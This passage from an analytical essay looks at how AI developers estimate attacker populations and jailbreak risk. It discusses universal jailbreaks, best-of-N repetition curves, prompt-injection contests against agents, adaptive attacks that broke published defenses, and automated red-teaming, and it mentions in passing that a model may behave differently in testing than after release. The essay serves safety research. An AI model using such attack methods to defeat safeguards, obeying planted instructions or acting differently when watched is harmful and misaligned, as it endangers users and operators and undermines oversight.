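The safeguards cut the average by 71 percent but hardly affect the most patient novices, whose share of the total risk rises from 14 to 44 percent, so the estimate becomes more sensitive to their number. If the experts were wrong and 2 percent of novices would persist for two years, with correspondingly fewer giving up after a month, the risk would be 14 percent higher than estimated without safeguards and 44 percent higher with them. Safeguards that work by exhausting people's patience leave a risk that depends mostly on the tail of $f$, which the experts know least about.

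### What the developer has to assume

The red team measures $E(r)$, and tests of the model's capabilities inform $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $Q$. The other inputs are expert estimates. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is generally better than no model. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose the inputs so that the errors overstate the risk.

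The developer starts by assuming that the assistant can raise the risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. A team of trained scientists with a large budget therefore adds nothing to the integral. This assumption is defensible if such a team gains little from the assistant, and the developer must support it with expert assessment of what the model can do. But the developer must reassess this for every more capable model, and testing the safeguards against novices' methods cannot reveal that the assumption has become false.

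The developer also assumes that attempts are independent. This assumption doesn't affect the expected number of successes, as long as each attempt's probability is right, but it does affect how many successes a bad year brings. If 100 attempts a year each have a 0.5 percent chance of success and are independent, the expected number of successes is 0.5 a year, and a year with five or more comes less than once in 5,000 years. The expected number is also 0.5 a year if nobody succeeds in 99 years out of 100 and, in the remaining year, a working method circulates and half of all attempts succeed. But that one year then has about 50 successes. Judged by a threshold on expected harm, the two situations are equally safe.

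A third assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed and spread evenly over the year, whatever the developer does. The developer also assumes that the model behaves the same way during testing as it will after release, which is a separate problem if the model itself may be the attacker.

### When one attacker's method reaches the rest

Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a procedure for turning any question into an input that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. The procedure must be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, so anyone who obtains it can use it, however much skill it took to find.

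Suppose one optimizer in the three-type example from the last section publishes a method, and a tenth of the casual attackers adopt it and succeed as often as optimizers do, 90 percent of the time. The overall success rate rises from 1.98 percent to about 10 percent. Optimizers are still one attacker in a thousand, so a developer that defined the types by skill would see no change in its prior. But the loss given the casual type has risen, so the developer's careful measurement of it is out of date.

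Criminals already trade attacks. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian cybercrime market, where members sell attack technology to each other, to study what leads attackers to adopt new methods on a large scale. In a market like that, attackers can buy methods they lack the skill to develop, so a method's price and availability may matter more than how many people could have invented it.

The safety case handles this with a simulation. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Each novice keeps the progress made so far and then advances as quickly as with an unguarded assistant. With Clymer and colleagues' example settings, the yearly risk takes three months to exceed the threshold. In the safety case, the developer promises to respond within one month by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, restricting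 access to the assistant. Clymer and colleagues say the one-month figure is arbitrary, but it leaves a margin of two months.

The lag exists because a novice still needs months of work after the safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a one-month response would be too slow for harms that someone could cause within days, and they leave those cases unresolved. Their simulation also assumes that the release of the jailbreak changes neither the number nor the timing of attempts. That is hard to accept, because people who had given up, or had never thought it worth starting, would have a reason to begin. Tripling the number of attempts would shorten the lag, though not to a third of its length, because the newcomers would start from nothing. Nobody has estimated how much shorter it would be.

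The month begins only when the developer notices the jailbreak. In the safety case, testers keep watching social media and black markets after release, and the developer buys jailbreaks if their price falls to what a novice might pay. This could work well against methods that spread, because a method that reaches thousands of novices will probably reach the testers too. It does little about an attacker who finds a method and keeps it private.

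### Who stays when the defense improves

A better defense shifts the mix in the opposite direction, toward stronger attackers. In Majumdar and Chavan's race for a vulnerability, a defense just strong enough to keep the weaker type away leaves only strong attackers.

Among 10,000 attackers in the proportions of the three-type example, 9,000 are casual, 990 are skilled and 10 are optimizers. Suppose a new defense drives away 90% of the casual attackers and half of the skilled ones, while those who stay succeed as often as before.

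| | Old defense | New defense |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10,000 | 1,405 |
| Successful attacks | 198 | 67.5 |
| Success rate | 1.98% | 4.8% |
| Optimizers among attackers | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Expected harm | 91,080 | 90,504 |

The new defense prevents two thirds of successful attacks, but the success rate more than doubles because the people who used to fail have left. A developer who tracked only the success rate would think the defense had made things worse, while one who counted successful attacks would think it had made them much better. Expected harm falls by less than 1 percent because the ten optimizers are still there.

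A Bayesian Stackelberg game can in principle handle this by giving every type the option of not attacking. The prior must then cover everyone who might attack, but a developer's logs record only those who attacked despite the defense in place at the time, so probabilities estimated from the logs leave out the people it deterred. If the developer then weakens the defense, perhaps because honest users complain about refusals, the casual attackers it had deterred can return, and the developer can't tell from the logs how many there are.

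Clymer and colleagues treat a fixed number of attempts as a cautious assumption here, because it still counts novices whom the safeguards would discourage from starting. But it underestimates the risk when news of a jailbreak, or of a more capable assistant, attracts people who would not otherwise have tried.

### Attackers who imitate another type

Some defenders try to learn an attacker's type from its behavior, as in Park and Dagher's honeypot model. Attackers who know this can change their behavior to control what the defender learns.

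*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B. Neither side gains or loses anything if an attack fails. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, so the attacker's expected gain is 0.75 from either target. Under the usual convention that ties are broken in the defender's favor, the attacker chooses A, and the defender's expected loss is 0.25.

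Suppose the defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs and infers them by trying different guard schedules and watching the responses. The attacker behaves throughout as if A were worth only 1 to it. The defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and splits the guard's time evenly. The attacker strikes A, gains 1.5 instead of 0.75, and doubles the defender's loss to 0.5. Its behavior fits the false type perfectly, so the defender can't tell it from an attacker who really values the targets equally.

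Gan and colleagues prove that this holds generally in security games of this kind. If the attacker can imitate any type, one of its best options is always to lead the defender to play the defender's maximin strategy, which makes the defender's worst case as good as possible. The defender can compute that strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so learning leaves it neither better nor worse off than knowing nothing would have.

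The defender can counter by committing in advance to a rule for using what it learns. In the example, whenever the evidence suggests that the attacker values the targets equally, the defender could guard A 50 percent of the time and B only 49 percent. An attacker pretending to value them equally must then attack B to keep up the pretense. This gives it only about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would get by behaving honestly, so it no longer benefits from this lie. For a finite list of types, Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds the best such rule, under which no type gains by imitating another.

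They scored each rule by the ratio of what the defender gets to what it would get from a truthful attacker, taking the worst ratio over all types. In randomly generated games, ignoring manipulation lowered this score very little. Once they added a type whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, every other type had a reason to imitate it. A defender who ignored manipulation then did far worse than one who used the best rule. The best rule sometimes came close to the result against a truthful attacker. How much manipulation matters depends on which types the defender considers possible, and an attacker who wants to do the most damage is a natural one to include.

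Their analysis also requires the attacker to keep up the pretense forever. They note that the attacker could gain more by dropping it once the defender has settled on a strategy, but they leave this case out because the defender would notice. Being noticed afterwards matters little to an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Suppose an optimizer sends a deployed model the same clumsy requests as casual users until its real attack is ready. Each request is then equally likely from either type, so by Bayes' rule the developer's odds that this user is an optimizer stay the same, even after a year of logs.

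### Counting attackers in red-teaming programs

A developer can also invite people to attack its system and count how many succeed. The AI company Anthropic has done this repeatedly with its constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen the inputs and outputs of its Claude models. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a program that offered participants up to 15,000 dollars to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active. They estimate that these people spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained a jailbreak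 that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The best participant got six fully detailed answers across all reports combined. The guarded model was a prototype that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a product that could be sold.

If the 183 participants were a random sample of possible attackers, their failure would show with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1.6 percent of attackers could find a universal jailbreak under the same conditions. That is useful information about common types, but if one attacker in a thousand could find such a jailbreak, a random group of 183 would include no such attacker 83 percent of the time.

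Sharma and colleagues chose the participants partly for experience, which should make them stronger than typical users, and partly for ethical judgment, which excludes the people a developer fears most. They concede that the group represents only a subset of potential adversaries. Payment also affected what the participants did. They earned rewards for passing an automated grader, and the most successful reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading instead of defeating the classifiers. Someone who wanted to use the information would have had no reason to exploit the grading, and would have had more reason than the participants to continue once an answer reached half the full detail.

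Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and a second jailbreak was borderline universal.

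About 1 percent of the participants got through, and 0.3 percent found a method that would work for others. A developer who had stopped counting on the fifth day would have reported zero for both. Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by acting on it, and the company didn't repair weaknesses during the week. A given person would therefore be less likely to succeed against the deployed product, but one success among 339 people was still enough to produce a method that others could have used.

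In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a successor to this system and several earlier designs. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered every question |
|---|---|---|---|
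| Last-generation design, retested | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads input and output together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | none at full detail |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | none |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability. The system refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, far less than the 2025 versions did. This is progress, but one vulnerability is too small a count to show how much. At the last-generation design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four on average, and a system no better than that design would show one or none about 12 percent of the time.

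The retest of the last-generation design also shows how much a failure to find jailbreaks depends on who is looking and for how long. The original program had found no universal jailbreak against the 2025 prototype. The retest used a later implementation of the same two-part design, set to refuse far less, and participants found four jailbreaks that got every question answered at half detail or better. They reported that each one took an average of 27 hours to find, which a determined individual could easily manage.

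A footnote about the third system in the table contains the most telling result for a prior over attackers. Participants in the reward program had found no jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question. Expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't report any such finding for the production system. But for the third system, the results from the people the developer had recruited and counted were reassuring about a defense that a few people outside that group could break.

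### Why most possible attacks never happen

There is a good case that such worries are exaggerated. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley observe that most internet users come to no apparent harm in a given year, even though many neglect basic precautions. If a system were only as secure as its weakest point, as is usually assumed, almost everyone should be a victim. Florêncio and Herley argue that most people escape harm because someone who attacks millions of people at once has to make a profit on average, and most technically possible attacks would lose money.

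Their example is a dog's name, which occasionally opens a bank account because the dog's owner used it to secure the account. To use invented figures, if the name opens one account in 10,000 and a thief can take 1,000 dollars from each, then knowing the name is worth an average of 10 cents per person. If finding it out costs a dollar, a thief who researches a million people spends a million dollars to steal 100,000. The attack loses money across many people, even though it looks easy when one imagines a single victim.

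This is good evidence about attackers who work at scale. A developer who assigns high probabilities to every attack that its testers can demonstrate will overestimate how often most of them occur, and may spend heavily on defending against attacks that nobody has a reason to attempt. For fraud, spam and account theft, the prior should be based on how profitable each attack is, and it should change when the attackers' costs do. If software cuts the cost of finding a dog's name to one cent, the same thief spends 10,000 dollars to steal 100,000, and an attack that was never worth attempting becomes profitable.

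The argument applies much less to an attacker with one particular target. The same dollar spent finding out the dog's name of someone known to have 500,000 dollars in the bank returns 50 dollars on average, even at odds of one in 10,000. Herley discusses this case in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. He separates attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from attacks that need work on each one. The targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so he needs victims worth much more than average, and this works only where value is visible and concentrated in a few places. Most people's bank accounts don't meet that condition, but a widely known AI model that could help with a weapon does.

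Such a model also changes how much work each attack takes. The thief had to find out a new name for every victim, whereas an attacker who discovers a universal jailbreak only has to search once and can use the result for every question, or sell it. And an attacker who wants to kill people, or who works for a state, doesn't have to make a profit. A developer can conclude from Florêncio and Herley's reasoning that there will be few such attackers, because few people have both the motive and the means. But it gives no reason to expect that costs that would ruin a thief would deter those few.

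## How repetition and feedback turn a weak attacker into a strong one

In the examples so far, each attacker has mostly had one attempt, and its type has determined how likely that attempt was to succeed. Real attackers can usually try again, and may lose a few seconds and a few cents on each refusal. Their strength therefore depends partly on their budget. Someone with no special skill who makes a thousand attempts may do as much damage as an expert who makes ten.

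### What a budget of attempts buys

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, whatever happened before. The attacker fails $K$ times in a row with probability $(1-q)^K$, so it succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-q)^K.$$

If $q$ is 0.01, this is 1 percent for one attempt, 60 percent for 90 attempts and 98 percent for 400.

In the three-type example, a casual attacker succeeded 1 percent of the time, a skilled one 10 percent and an optimizer 90 percent. If attempts are independent, the casual attacker's chance of succeeding at least once reaches 10 percent after 11 attempts and 90 percent after 230. That is a ninetyfold increase, with no change in anyone's skill or in the accuracy of the prior over people.

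Improving the defense helps less than one might hope, because halving $q$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, only doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs. To limit an attacker with 1,000 attempts to a 10 percent chance of success, a developer has to reduce $q$ to about one in 9,500. The developer can also try to limit the number of attempts, $K$, for instance by banning accounts.

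This applies only if the attempts differ from one another. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that they had switched off the randomness in the model's answers and were sending it the same text each time, so their hundred attempts were close to one attempt copied a hundred times. After finding the mistake, they switched the randomness on and reran the whole experiment.

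*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but cautions that it may not fit when requests differ in difficulty or attackers adapt. Unequal difficulty slows the attacker down, while adaptation speeds it up.

### When some requests are harder than others

Developers usually test a model on many harmful requests and report the share it answers. Suppose two models each answer 1 percent of attempts on average. The first answers each request 1 percent of the time. The second answers a tenth of the requests 9.1 percent of the time and the rest 0.1 percent of the time.

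| Attempts per request | Requests answered, equal difficulty | Requests answered, unequal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 90 | 60% | 18% |
| 400 | 98% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 98% |

A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish the models. But in the second model, the attacker succeeds on the easy requests early and is left with the hard ones, so reaching 98 percent takes ten times as many attempts. For any mixture of requests with different chances of success per attempt $q$, the average chance of failing $K$ times is at least as high as the chance calculated from the average $q$, because $(1-q)^K$ is a convex function of $q$.

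A developer who put the average rate into the formula would therefore be too pessimistic about the requests as a group and too optimistic about the easy ones. An attacker who wants an answer to an easy request has a 90 percent chance of getting it after 25 attempts, rather than the 230 calculated from the average rate.

Repeated attempts on real models bring diminishing gains. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) submitted random variations of each of 159 harmful requests until the model gave a harmful answer or they had used 10,000 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's leading models, answered 0.6 percent of the requests when they asked once in plain words, 41 percent within 100 variations, and 78 percent within 10,000. If all the requests had been equally hard, the 41 percent answered within 100 attempts would have risen to 99.5 percent within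 1,000.

The attack was cheap as well. Running it with 100 variations against OpenAI's GPT-4o cost 9 dollars and succeeded on half of the requests.

### The dispute over the curve

If the slowdown follows a regular curve, a developer can measure attack success at a small budget and predict it at a budget too large to test. Researchers disagree about which curve it follows.

Write $S(K)$ for the share of requests that yield within $K$ attempts. Hughes and colleagues found that their data lay close to a power law,

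$$-\ln S(K) = a\,K^{-b},$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each model. The two figures for Claude, at 100 and 10,000 attempts, give a $b$ of about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the budget then nearly halves $-\ln S(K)$, and the share answered would reach about 88 percent at 100,000 attempts. When Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the result at 10,000, their forecasts for text were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable.

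That was an observed pattern, and Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a reason for it. They assume that every request has its own fixed success rate and that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The smaller $\alpha$ is, the more requests have rates very close to zero. For large $K$, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to $K^{-\alpha}$. A developer who has measured $S(n)$ at a small budget $n$ can therefore estimate

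$$1-S(K) \;\approx\; \big(1-S(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{K}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

In one of their simulations, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 4, so the average success rate is 9 percent per attempt. The first 100 attempts all fail for 26 percent of requests, and the first 1,000 all fail for 11 percent. If every request had the average success rate, the first 100 attempts would all fail for only one request in 14,000.

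Feng and colleagues tested the method on real attacks. It used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error below two percentage points (1.66 in the abstract and 1.25 in the introduction), compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that repetition improves some attacks faster than others. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A developer who ranks attacks by a single attempt may therefore prepare for the wrong one. They warn that the fitted parameters describe one set of requests and one attack, so a forecast may fail if either changes.

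Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no clean power law. Biroli worked with open language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, fitted a statistical model to at most 100 variations per request, and checked it on two of the language models against a separate run of 10,000 variations. In this account, the success rates of different requests are roughly log-normal, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. The exponent then grows with the number of attempts. In one experiment, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. This matters when an attacker can make many attempts, because ten times as many attempts leave 40 percent of the unbroken requests still unbroken with an exponent of 0.4, but only 1 percent with an exponent of 2.

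Biroli's forecasts of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, while the Beta model's were off by about 1.7 and 1.9. This is decent evidence for a drifting exponent, but it comes only from small models. Most of the experiments also used an attack that requires access to the model's internals. Nobody has settled which curve fits the leading commercial models. If the exponent drifts upward, a developer who estimates it at a small budget and treats it as fixed will underestimate what an attacker can achieve with a large one.

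Biroli also shows that when two models have the same average difficulty, the one whose requests vary more in difficulty is weaker against a few attempts but stronger against very many, because its hardest requests take more attempts to succeed. A developer who compares the models by their attack success rates on a single attempt could therefore choose the one that is weaker against a persistent attacker.

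All three curves approach 100 percent as the budget grows. In all three, every request has some chance of succeeding, however small, so a good fit can't show whether some requests would never succeed. Hughes and colleagues suggest that repetition may eventually work on any request, but say this needs confirming at much larger budgets.

### Requests that hold out

Zhang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that repetition is enough to make a weak attacker strong. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests on three open models. Without a defense, the random search of Hughes and colleagues alone got answers to between 62 and 92 percent of the requests. When Zhang and colleagues added a published defense that has the model assess each request before answering it, the same search got answers to at most 3 percent on any model. The strongest attack they tried against this defense got answers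 to 67, 22 and 15 percent on the three models, or 24, 8 and 1 percent if only answers with operationally useful detail count.

Repeating an attack does not always make it succeed, at least not within a hundred attempts. Repetition multiplies a method's chance of success, so it helps little when that chance is close to zero. On one of the models, two attacks with the same budget reached success rates of 3 percent and 67 percent. An attacker using the weaker method would have gained far more by switching methods than by doubling its budget.

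But a hundred failures are too few to show that a request is safe. If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success, the chance that every attempt fails is about 61 percent over 100 attempts and less than 1 percent over 1,000. Biroli's experiments made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and under the stricter grading, up to 43 of 400 requests ended with no successful attempt. That is stronger evidence that some requests are very hard, though a success rate of up to about 0.03 percent is still plausible after 10,000 failures.

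Grading matters because the formula for repeated attempts also applies to the grader's mistakes. If an automated grader wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, then after 100 attempts it will record at least one success on 63 percent of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to an older model, Llama 2, a hundred times each. One grader counted a success on every request and another on half of them. Biroli had people check answers without seeing the verdicts of two graders, and they agreed with 14 percent of one grader's flags and 79 percent of the other's. Some published curves may therefore rise partly because graders make mistakes, although Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand.

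Zhang and colleagues also found a case in which the defense that stopped more attempts did slightly worse against a persistent attacker. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, the self-assessment defense stopped 99.8 percent of attempts and a separate classifier stopped 95.6 percent. Of 10,000 attempts, 100 per request, about 20 got past self-assessment and about 440 got past the classifier. But the 20 successes were spread over 12 requests, while the 440 were concentrated on 10. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of self-assessment to the model judging the request afresh each time, which lets the attacker keep asking until the model makes a mistake.

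### Two public competitions

People in a competition try whatever attacks they can think of, while a script repeats one method. Two large competitions tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks such as reading email or editing code. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in the spring of 2025, in which participants attacked agents either directly in conversation or through material the agents read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest devoted to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. To succeed in the later contest, a participant generally had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it appearing in the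 agent's reply to the user.

| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Models broken at least once | all | all |

The success rate in the first contest depends heavily on how one counts the same attacks. About 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues divide the successes by user sessions instead, which gives an average of 12.7 percent. Counted by pairs of model and harmful behavior, the rate is 100 percent, because at least one attempt succeeded for every pair. A company that has to keep one particular action from ever happening needs this last rate, or an estimate of it for the number of attempts the company expects.

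In the later contest, the success rate per attempt ran from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A defender facing a fixed number of attacks would be much safer with Opus 4.5. But successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so further attempts kept producing successes even against the strongest. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, which at a 0.5 percent success rate comes to about 60 successes.

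Those successes were spread very unevenly. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If every scenario had been equally hard for Opus 4.5 and had drawn the same number of attempts, participants with a success rate of 0.5 percent would have broken it in about 30. They attempted some scenarios more than others, which explains some of the gap, but differences in difficulty probably explain much of the rest.

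The 24 unbroken scenarios may partly reflect progress since 2025, when every model failed on every target. But the earlier contest averaged nearly 1,900 attempts for each pair of model and target, while Opus 4.5 faced a little over 300 per scenario, and its attackers also had to conceal the attack, which made success harder. With six times as many attempts, they might have broken several more scenarios.

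The success rate per attempt also averages over people. Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. One of them produced a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. That person is much closer to the strong attacker type in the earlier sections than to the average participant.

Both teams later replayed successful attacks to see whether they worked elsewhere. Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successes for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against 15 models. The share that worked ranged from 2.5 percent on Opus 4.5 to 53 percent on Alibaba's open model Qwen3 VL 235B. Zou and colleagues filtered their successes with a stricter automated judge, kept up to five for each pair, 4,700 in all, and tested them on 19 models. A single attack broke a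 model on 20 to 60 percent of the targets, and ten attacks broke most models on nearly all of them.

These rates are much higher than 3 percent because every attack in the collections had already worked at least once. They are a better guide to what someone with a stock of proven attacks could do than to what a newcomer would achieve. Someone who breaks the strongest model, Opus 4.5, can probably break the weaker ones too. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, while those that had broken Qwen3 VL almost never worked on Opus 4.5.

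The contests were easier than real attacks in some respects. In the later one, participants saw the agent's whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They did not test attacks built up over several turns.

### Attackers who learn from failure

The independent attempts in the formula ignore everything that came before. An adaptive attacker uses each failure to choose the next attempt, so its chance of success can change as it goes. If the chance on attempt $i$, given that all earlier attempts failed, is $q_i$, then the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

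$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-q_i).$$

Suppose $q_1$ is 1 percent and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise its chance of success on the next attempt by one percentage point. Over 20 attempts, it has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 18 percent for an attacker who stays at 1 percent. How quickly $q_i$ rises in practice depends on the attacker's skill and on what each reply reveals.

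In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers had a language model attack one of the company's GPT-5-series models to make it disobey an instruction that should have taken priority. The attacker either made separate attempts or made the same number in sequence, seeing each result before writing the next attempt. More attempts helped in both cases, but the sequential attacker succeeded on more of the test problems with the same number of queries, and its advantage grew as that number increased.

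A curve fitted to independent attempts therefore gives no upper bound on an adaptive attacker's success. A request may have a very low $q$ only because random variation is a poor way to attack it. Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that improve step by step from the model.

The best-known demonstration is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defenses. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them, usually based on fixed collections of known attacks or general-purpose automated attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defense with methods that use the results of earlier attempts to revise later ones, and they gave these methods plenty of computing power.

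Most of the defenses then failed more than 90 percent of the time. For two that change the model's prompt, the failure rate rose from about 1 percent against the fixed attacks to above 95 percent. For a third, which trains the model on examples of attacks, it rose from 2 percent to 96 percent. A few did somewhat better. One filter let through 71 percent of attacks, and one detector let through 76 percent when the attacker knew nothing about how it worked and 95 percent when the attacker knew everything.

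They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of scenarios and defenses, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated attack succeeded in 69 percent. This compares the best result from all the participants with the result of one program, so it doesn't show that a typical participant did better than the program. But the combined result is still relevant to developers of popular products, who also face many attackers.

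The two prompting defenses are a real example of the earlier arithmetic of averages. If one attacker in a thousand adapts and the rest reuse known attacks, the average success rate against them is only 1.1 percent.

Nasr and colleagues say they aimed to find out whether each defense works, and they did not measure how much effort it takes to break one. They assume an attacker with ample computing power, as is usual in security research. In their view, a defense that can be broken with a day's work on a computer cluster doesn't deserve to be called secure.

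That standard makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on a defense completely, but a developer also needs to know how much the defense raises the price of an attack. If an attacker's strength depends partly on its budget, a defense that raises the price from $1 to $10,000 stops many attackers who would otherwise have succeeded, even if a patient team still succeeds 95 percent of the time. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker's costs decide whether it attacks at all. The results of Nasr and colleagues show that adaptive attackers can beat these defenses, but not how rare such attackers are or how much money they need. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. They also tested each defense in its own setting, so a difference between 71 and 96 percent doesn't show which defense is better.

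### Training against an automated attacker

A developer can build an adaptive attacker and train its model to withstand it. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, an attacking model that Wallace and colleagues trained alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned them for resisting while still finishing their tasks. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and OpenAI describes it as the largest documented safety training run.

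To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues reused scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, which has no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human participants when it wrote an attack without testing it first. It did considerably better when it could test its attempts on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red is not better than people in every way, since people may find kinds of attack that it does not.

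Another of their tests shows that a larger budget doesn't always make up for a lack of skill. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attempted ten tasks that required stealing data from a coding agent. They did about equally well on the easy tasks. On the harder ones, GPT-5.5 stopped making progress no matter how much text it produced, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

An attacker may not need many attempts on the real target if it can practice on a simulation. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office as a small business, and GPT-Red practiced on a simulation of it before attacking the real one. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order an item worth over 100 dollars and offer it for 50 cents, and canceling another customer's order. A developer who counted only the attempts in its own logs would have missed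 most of the attacker's work, which happened in the simulation.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, which made the model much more resistant. In a repeat of the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each successive model, to below 4 percent against GPT-5.6. On one especially hard category of attack, the share resisted rose from 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 percent for GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest, none succeeded. They ran these tests without the other protections in a real product, which would lower an attacker's chances further.

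The benefit of repeating an attack depends on how the 4 percent success rate is spread across scenarios. If GPT-Red had a 4 percent chance of breaking each scenario on every run, 17 independent runs would break about half of them. If it always broke one scenario in 25 and never broke the others, runs after the first would break no new ones.

It is also unclear how far the protection extends to attackers unlike GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all agentic coding out of training to use as tests. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, and up to 89 percent. This is good evidence that it learned something more general than a list of known attacks. But GPT-Red wrote most of the test attacks as well as the training attacks, so the tests mainly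 measure how well GPT-5.6 resists new attacks from the same attacker it was trained against.

The human attacks came from a different source, but people wrote them for earlier models, before GPT-5.6 existed. Replaying them is a fixed test of the kind Nasr and colleagues found misleading. A perfect score shows that GPT-5.6 resists those particular attacks, but the people who wrote them might well find others that work if they could try again.

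There is reason to expect more from this training than from the attack-trained defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, because those defenses learned from examples that changed little or not at all during training, while GPT-Red kept searching for new weaknesses as its opponents improved. Nasr and colleagues say that in earlier work on image recognition, only this sort of training on attacks produced real robustness, and it did so against the kinds of attack used in the training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red was trained less on images, attacks that unfold over several turns, and requests for forbidden information. An attacker who specializes in one of these may gain much more from persistence than the 4 percent suggests. To find out, OpenAI would need to let skilled outsiders attack GPT-5.6 itself and give them enough time to learn from their failures.

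## What an attacker learns by querying a deployed model

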